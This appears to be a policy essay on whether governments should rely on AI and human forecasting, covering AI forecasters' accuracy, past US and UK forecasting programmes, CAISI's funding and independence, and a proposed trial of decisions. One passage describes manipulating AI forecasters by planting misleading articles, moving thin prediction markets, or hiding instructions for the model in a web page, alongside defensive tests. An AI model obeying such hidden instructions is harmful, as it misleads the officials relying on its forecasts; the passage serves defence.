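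The models also overestimated the probability of rare events. In a city-building game, researchers asked them about disasters and other events with a true probability averaging 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. An official who believed 15% instead of 1.5% would be willing to pay ten times too much for protection. Part of this error comes from how the researchers chose the questions, because any forecaster who is unsure will look too high on events selected for being rare. The models ran with little or no extended reasoning and without the research tools of a commercial forecaster, so a specialised system might do better on all these tests.

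Long-range forecasts are the hardest to judge. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that good geopolitical forecasts may be possible only a few years ahead, and that the limit for AI may be much shorter. ForecastBench has questions with ten-year horizons, but none of those can resolve before 2034.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave models past data on COVID-19 cases, measles, house prices and hyperinflation, all of which can grow faster and faster and then stop. They mostly did not tell the models what the numbers measured. At long range, more capable models made worse forecasts because they raised the top of their range to follow the growth. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, then gave a central forecast about seven million times too high.

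Yes-or-no questions hid this problem. Two models may give the same probability that cases will exceed 1,000, even if one puts the top of its range at 50,000 cases and the other at 50 million. Since most tests use yes-or-no questions, a government should also ask AI forecasters for ranges and score those.

The pattern may not be general. Merrill and colleagues did not find it for influenza, which grew less explosively. They did find it in Freeciv, but when Lee and colleagues used the same game six months later, more capable models did better at every horizon. The models' upper estimates were also too low this time. At the longest range, about 56% of results exceeded a level that at most 25% should have passed. Officials therefore can't correct an AI system's long-range forecasts simply by adjusting them up or down. This matters for forecasts of AI progress, because time horizons and computing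 power have both grown exponentially, and growth in either could slow down or speed up.

It is also unclear how well AI forecasters handle questions that depend on a few people's intentions or on secret information. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment argues that machines rely on the past when data are sparse and conditions are changing. People also have to reason from the past, so this doesn't prove that they would do better. Good Judgment sensibly proposes a new competition with questions from real decisionmakers, several time ranges, and forecasts that people and machines can update.

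### Shared errors, manipulation and conflicts of interest

FutureSearch and Preseen gave almost the same answer about colds, but two systems can agree because they make the same mistake. Wilson reports that, among outside developers who answered a survey, the ten who placed highest in the spring FutureEval season all used recent versions of GPT-5, and nine used GPT-5.4. If the errors of ten systems have a correlation of 0.8, the ten are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Members of a human panel can also share errors, but if several government departments and their advisers all use one model, a single error could affect them all.

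Relying on AI forecasts would also give outsiders a reason to influence them. Someone who wanted officials to expect weak Chinese models could publish misleading articles for the system to find. They could also bet heavily on a prediction market with few traders, which would move the price that many AI forecasters use. They might even hide instructions to the model in a web page. CAISI has shown that some models are much more likely than others to follow such instructions. Officials could test how easily a system is misled by planting false evidence and measuring how far the forecast moves. They could also compare forecasts made with and without market prices, and require a person to check the few sources that matter most.

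The company that makes a model could also influence its forecasts. Harford is uneasy about relying on forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. The conflict of interest is greatest when the subject is AI. Google DeepMind and xAI both enter systems in ForecastBench, and a government might ask such a system how soon its maker's next model will be dangerous. Even a small bias in training could tilt the answer in the company's favor. Asking models from several companies would help, unless the companies all benefit from the same answer.

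AI forecasters have also been wrong about AI without any sign of deliberate bias. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution in September. People have underestimated AI progress for years, and replacing them with AI systems trained on their writing may not fix the problem.

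### Combining people and machines

Good Judgment recommends using superforecasters and AI together, and already uses AI to generate questions and write reports. Combining them makes statistical sense because averaging forecasts reduces error more when the forecasters' errors are less correlated. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + r)/2. Averaging a person's forecast with a model's would therefore reduce the error by 25% if the correlation were 0.5, compared with only 5% for two similar AI models with a correlation of 0.9.

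Combining a person's forecast with a model's helps only if the person is accurate enough. If the person's squared error is twice the model's and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, a simple average is about 10% worse than the model alone. Organisations should therefore record the AI's forecast before anyone changes it, then score both versions. If the changes don't improve accuracy after a few hundred questions, people should stop making them.

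Some benefits of human forecasting don't depend on accuracy. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to having one write an essay. The result may be excellent, but the person misses the experience of thinking it through. Experts and officials who work on a forecast together may discover they disagree about what a policy is for. Governments can keep that benefit by having officials write down their own probability and reasons before they see the AI's answer, at least for major decisions.

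### What governments should pay for instead

Once forecasts cost a few dollars, choosing what to ask becomes more important than paying people to answer. An official could start with a decision and have AI systems forecast a hundred events that might affect it. A human panel would then forecast only the few events where the answer would change the decision and the systems either disagree or have a poor record. De Neufville argues that decisionmakers rarely know what to do with a single probability. They need to know why something is likely and what would change it, and at these prices they can now ask many follow-up questions.

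Governments should spend much of the money this saves on validating the AI forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* offers developers $175,000 a year in prizes, a small sum for evidence every government can use. A government could add its own questions to a test like this. If five AI systems answered 300 questions at $8 per forecast, the forecasts would cost $12,000. Paying ten people $50 each per question to answer 100 of them would add $50,000. Human forecasters are still needed because a human baseline quickly becomes outdated, as ForecastBench shows. Writing clear questions and settling disputed answers would probably take more staff time than the forecasting.

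Confidential forecasting requires a secure system. A question such as "What will Chinese companies do if we tighten chip controls in March?" reveals a possible plan to whoever runs the model, and the system's web searches may reveal it to others. Governments could run a model on their own computers with no internet connection, but they would lose the fast web research that is AI's main advantage. Officials could instead have an outside system research the general subject, copy the results onto the secure network, and have a second model there combine them with the secret documents. They would need to test this arrangement separately, because a commercial system's public track record would not apply to it.

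Governments could also test models quickly on past cases from their own files whose outcomes never became public, such as whether a foreign ministry accepted a private offer. A model can't have learned these outcomes from the internet, so there is much less risk that the answers have leaked to it. Officials would still have to choose the cases without regard to how they turned out, and remove documents written after the date of each question. For forecasts about AI, governments also need prompt, consistently defined data on capabilities, use and incidents. Without it, nobody can resolve the questions and score the forecasts, however little they cost to produce.

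## Whether governments use the forecasts and measurements they get

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, argued that donors should stop paying for forecasting. By his estimate, effective altruists had put nearly $100 million into it, yet he saw no proof that it had led to better decisions. Charities that hand out mosquito nets, by contrast, can point to about 200,000 lives saved. He compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans look for problems to solve with it. He also noted that most of the money had gone to platforms and software, whereas he would have expected it to go to teams of forecasters working on important questions if anyone badly needed the answers.

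Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that much of the use is confidential. He said the institute had advised senior US national security officials and had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards more capable models need, including safeguards against biological weapons. His clearest public example is Coefficient Giving's call for new AI benchmarks. The institute heard that its 2022 tournament had played a role in the call, and the funder's announcement cites the tournament. Rosenberg conceded that forecasters had often underestimated AI progress, that their forecasts needed more in-depth research, and that it was still hard to fit conditional forecasts to decisionmakers' needs. He was unsure whether the work would have enough effect in future.

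Rosenberg disclosed that his job depends on the answer. Abramovitch would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful, so his criticism goes against his own interest.

To prove his case, Abramovitch would have to show that the people who received forecasts chose what they would have chosen anyway. A lack of public successes is weak evidence of that when many likely users keep their decisions secret. Rosenberg would have to show, for at least a few decisions, what the user planned before seeing the forecast, what they did afterwards, and why the change was an improvement. Citations and meetings with officials can't show this. One critic suggested that the institute had made companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters think human extinction so unlikely. The critic offered no evidence, but a forecast can influence a decision without improving it.

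The benchmark call comes closest to meeting this standard, but the decisionmaker was a philanthropic funder that also pays for the institute's research. The institute shares its confidential cases with its funders, who have an interest in believing they chose well. A reviewer with a security clearance and no stake in the outcome could examine the same cases and publish their conclusions without revealing the details.

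The two men also disagree about what to compare forecasting with. Rosenberg prefers to compare it with think tanks and research groups such as Epoch AI, few of which could pass the mosquito-net test either. His comparison is better for a government, whose alternatives to forecasting are mostly other kinds of information.

### The American tournament and prediction market

US intelligence agencies tried to use forecasting long before this dispute. Starting in 2010, their research agency, IARPA, backed two forecasting projects. One was the tournament that produced the first superforecasters. Teams of researchers competed to get the most accurate probabilities from groups of volunteers. The tournament covered 500 questions over four years and drew more than a million forecasts, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project,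 recruited 3,365 volunteers. By its own account, its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of the four rival teams, and about 34% more accurate than a market whose traders were intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

The other project was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network, where about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts by trading contracts for points instead of money. For example, if a contract would be worth one point in the event of a North Korean nuclear test, a trading price of 0.60 points implied about a 60% chance of a test.

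*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports by posting 99 forecasts from 41 reports on the market as questions. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence", so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied. The market's probabilities were on average 0.114 closer to what happened than the analysts' estimates.

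Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, reanalysed the data and found a problem. The five readers had also given their own probabilities before reading the reports, and these were about as accurate as the market's:

| Source of the probabilities | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view, before reading the report | 0.194 |
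| Readers' first estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The readers' final views were more accurate than the market, but the difference could be due to chance. Their estimates of what the reports implied also tended to follow their own opinions, so the study may not have measured the reports' accuracy. Mandel concluded that the data neither established nor ruled out that the market was more accurate.

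The third row should still worry officials, because the probabilities that experienced analysts drew from these reports were no more accurate than answering 50% every time. Either the forecasts were poor or the wording obscured their meaning. Officials who read such reports also have to translate words into probabilities, probably with less practice than the analysts.

Hardly anyone used the market's forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the two projects. One interviewee estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the market, or about one for every 10,000 to 20,000 forecasts. The agencies circulated the Good Judgment Project's training material, but none of the 25 knew of any attempt to include forecasts from polls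 like the tournament's in a finished report.

The market also lacked a permanent host agency. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was not a research agency's job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Britain launched its own forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 took part each month. Forecasters used only public information to answer 30 to 40 questions at a time, on subjects from a possible Chinese invasion of Taiwan to Arctic sea ice. The site ranked them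 by accuracy.

Unlike the American market, Cosmic Bazaar belonged to people who write assessments. The office of Britain's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment runs it, according to INFER, an American platform that shared a set of questions with it that closed at the start of 2024. This may help explain why Cosmic Bazaar outlasted its pilot stage. The participation figures show that officials enjoy forecasting, or at least keep doing it, but not whether a minister ever chose differently because of a result. Samotin and colleagues suggested studying the programme to learn how design affects use, and the British government is best placed to do that.

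INFER began as Foretell, a project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and moved to a University of Maryland laboratory in January 2022 (Russell, 2022, *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking*). INFER aimed for every major US policy decision to draw on crowd forecasts, but a grant from Open Philanthropy helped pay for the project, according to INFER's *A look back at 2022 and where we’re headed* (2022). RAND relaunched the platform under its own name in September 2024, but has since closed the programme and kept its website as an archive.

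INFER had tried to fix one of the earlier projects' main faults. According to its *2023 in review*, it held workshops to break officials' concerns down into questions forecasters could answer, and changed how it reported the results. RAND says it used the forecasts to inform its research and policy analysis, but this use puts another organisation between the forecaster and the official. The platform also had three hosts in a few years, all outside the departments it was meant to serve, so no department had to defend the platform's budget.

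### Why officials ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues sorted their 25 interviewees' answers into five possible causes, and an answer could count towards more than one. Fifteen interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics, 14 to officials' lack of interest in probabilities, and 12 to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two blamed difficulty of use, and two blamed methods that outsiders could not follow.

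These counts are a rough guide. Most of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects or to the researchers. The main question was also how to make new projects last, not why the old ones had failed, so a recommendation to find a senior sponsor could be counted as evidence that officials lacked interest. Still, the detailed answers describe several problems that a government could fix.

One problem is that organisers, rather than officials, often wrote the questions. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the early tournaments chose questions that were easy to write and score, at the expense of their relevance to policy. Stastny and Lehner give an invented example in which a report warns of "widespread internal violence" in a country. The forecasting question becomes whether two groups will have a clash that kills at least 100 people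 within a week, with at least ten dead on each side. An official deciding whether to evacuate an embassy cares about widespread violence, but the forecast gives only the probability of that specific clash.

FAS proposes that officials help write the questions and get a simple way to request forecasts. Several narrow questions about the same concern would also be more useful than one. For the embassy, these might cover fighting in the capital, airport closures and attacks on foreigners.

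Another complaint was that the probabilities came without reasons. One interviewee found that readers struggled to interpret a number without the reasoning behind it, and neither American project collected that reasoning systematically. Others wanted to know who the forecasters were, how the method worked and how accurate it had been. Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed current and former officials and also recommends giving forecasts context. Providing context has become much easier because AI forecasters produce their reasons and sources along with the number.

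Even a well-explained probability may not tell an official what to do if they haven't worked out the threshold at which the best choice changes. Such an official will reasonably find a forecast of 20% as useless as one of 40%. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on which of those two numbers is right, but that can't be true in general, since the threshold may lie between them. Whoever writes the briefing should therefore list the options, estimate the threshold, and say which side of it the forecast falls on. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, similarly recommended building predictions into a framework for making decisions.

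In a 2026 competition, the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, supplied forecasts on five AI scenarios and a four-page template like those officials use to brief political leaders. According to *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy*, an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, so a literature review of AI risks is little help.

The lack of an owner is probably the most damaging problem, because it leaves nobody responsible for fixing the other problems. Ten interviewees said a new programme should go in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and eight chose the National Intelligence Council. Many also wanted a senior champion, preferably one who controls funding. A champion can get a programme started quickly but may leave within a year or two, so the programme also needs its own budget line and a legal duty to report.

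Fifteen of the 25 would go further and require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. A narrower rule might avoid that by requiring an explanation only when the crowd's probability differed from the analysts' own by, say, 20 percentage points or more. Analysts would write fewer explanations, and officials would have more reason to read them.

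Fear of blame is harder to deal with. An analyst who gives an attack a 15% chance may have to explain that number if the attack happens, so vague wording is safer. Interviewees thought middle managers in particular disliked a system that would record their mistakes and count a junior analyst's forecast as much as a senior one's. Agencies could publish scores for whole offices, keep individual scores out of performance reviews, and avoid judging anyone on a single question. Cosmic Bazaar's public rankings suit people who enjoy competing, but compulsory rankings would probably make cautious analysts more cautious.

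Analysts' ignorance about the market is the cheapest problem to fix. One analyst had assumed that the participants were bored colleagues without enough to do. Another interviewee thought a few stories of forecasts that had changed important decisions would persuade analysts better than any rigorous study. They might, but telling only the success stories will mislead staff, so an agency should also publish the full record of its forecasts.

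### Whether tests fare better

Test results should have fewer of these problems. A test of a new model concerns a product that a developer is about to release, it comes with examples of what the model did, and the developer can act on it immediately. The results may therefore change a company's decision rather than a government's. AISI found a sharp rise in the time needed to get past safeguards against biological misuse, which is what one would expect if companies were acting on testers' findings, although they may have strengthened their safeguards for other reasons.

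A government or company can show that a test changed its decision only if it recorded its plans before the result. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, does not show how many network operators used the four days' warning to fix anything. The testing bodies could find out cheaply by asking a sample of operators a month later.

Tests can also start from an agency's needs. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it developed through a partnership with CAISI. It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. ("CAISSI" is CAISI's new abbreviation. Its full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

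### CAISI's money and independence

CAISI is short of the staff it needs to run tests and the standing it needs for officials to listen. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

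IFP wants at least $84 million a year and 184 staff, or about $457,000 per person, including computing and other costs. The table shows how many people other budgets would support at that rate, not actual staff numbers.

| Budget | Millions of dollars a year | Staff at IFP's cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's maximum for fiscal 2026 | 10 | 22 |
| House bill, for 2027 to 2032 | 20 | 44 |
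| America First Policy Institute's proposal | 50–100 | 110–219 |
| IFP's proposal | 84 | 184 |

The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June, but the money would still need a separate appropriation. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because the centre couldn't use extra money to hire experts beyond it.

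CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. It hired and fired a director within days in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. An acting director with another full-time job is poorly placed to urge a cabinet secretary to accept an unwelcome test result.

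IFP thinks CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size, and wants it to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet-level official. Part of this may be happening. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to its science office director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

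Supporters of the arrangement hope it will bring CAISI more attention and money. Critics fear that political staff will soften its findings to please the technology industry. The critics have some reason to worry, because CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. White House officials may now learn of a dangerous result sooner, but state governments, hospitals and foreign allies don't learn of it at all.

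A government can have a direct line from CAISI to senior officials without that drawback if the rules for publication are separate from the chain of command. CAISI could brief the officials as soon as it has a result and publish a version without dangerous details within, say, 30 days. If the White House held a report back, CAISI would say so publicly and give the general reason, much as METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions. National statistical agencies protect themselves from similar pressure by announcing publication dates in advance.

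The International AI Safety Report reaches many governments at once, and Rosenberg points out that it cites his institute's research, so forecasts can influence officials who have never visited a forecasting site. But it is a long review written for dozens of countries, so an official can't learn from it which option to choose. It also takes months to write, which makes it better suited to decisions that take months too, such as what to put in a safety law.

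### A trial that measures decisions

Mandel wants the intelligence agencies to give the same questions to a prediction market and to analysts working in their usual way, and to vary one thing at a time, such as whether analysts use words or numbers. That would test accuracy more fairly. A government deciding whether forecasts are worth buying also needs a trial of how they affect decisions. One participant in the 2026 dispute said she was working on a randomised trial involving forecasts.

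A trial of decisions could work as follows:

1. Several departments list decisions due in the next six months that depend on an uncertain event.
2. Before getting any new information, the responsible official records the option they favour, their probability for the event, and what would change their mind.
3. A computer randomly chooses half the decisions. For those, the official gets a two-page forecast with reasons and its implications for each option. For the rest, the official gets only the usual briefing.
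4. The official decides, and the organisers compare the choice with the one recorded earlier.
5. Reviewers who don't know which decisions had forecasts rate the quality of the reasoning.

The comparison group is essential because officials also change their minds without a forecast. If 10% of choices change with the usual briefing and 25% with a forecast, the trial would need about 100 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An official who sees forecasts for some decisions may start to think differently about the others, so it might be better to assign whole offices to one group or the other. But decisions from the same office resemble each other, so the trial would then need more of them. With ten decisions per office and a correlation of 0.1 between them, it would need 1.9 times as many, or about 380 in total.

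A government could run the same trial with test results or company data in place of forecasts to find out which changes the most decisions per dollar spent. It should start with the fullest version of each, because if a probability presented with reasons and options changes no decisions, a bare probability is very unlikely to do better.

A forecast can change a decision without improving it. If 25 officials change their choice after seeing a forecast and 16 of the changes turn out well, that is weak evidence that the forecast helped, because officials who switched at random would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Often nobody will know how the rejected option would have turned out.

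Exercises can partly make up for this. Officials would work through old cases from government files without knowing the outcomes. The organisers would set a penalty in advance for each combination of option and outcome, so that they could score every choice. Samotin and colleagues cite experiments in which small differences in probability influenced national security professionals' decisions. However, participants in an exercise are told to read the forecast, while officials making real decisions may never open it. The organisers of the live trial should therefore also record whether each forecast arrived before the decision and whether the official read it.

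Some of the most important decisions, such as whether to tighten chip controls, come up too rarely for a randomised trial. For these, officials can write down their preferred option and reasons before they see a forecast or test result. A year later, a reviewer with clearance could compare that note with what they did and ask them to explain any difference.
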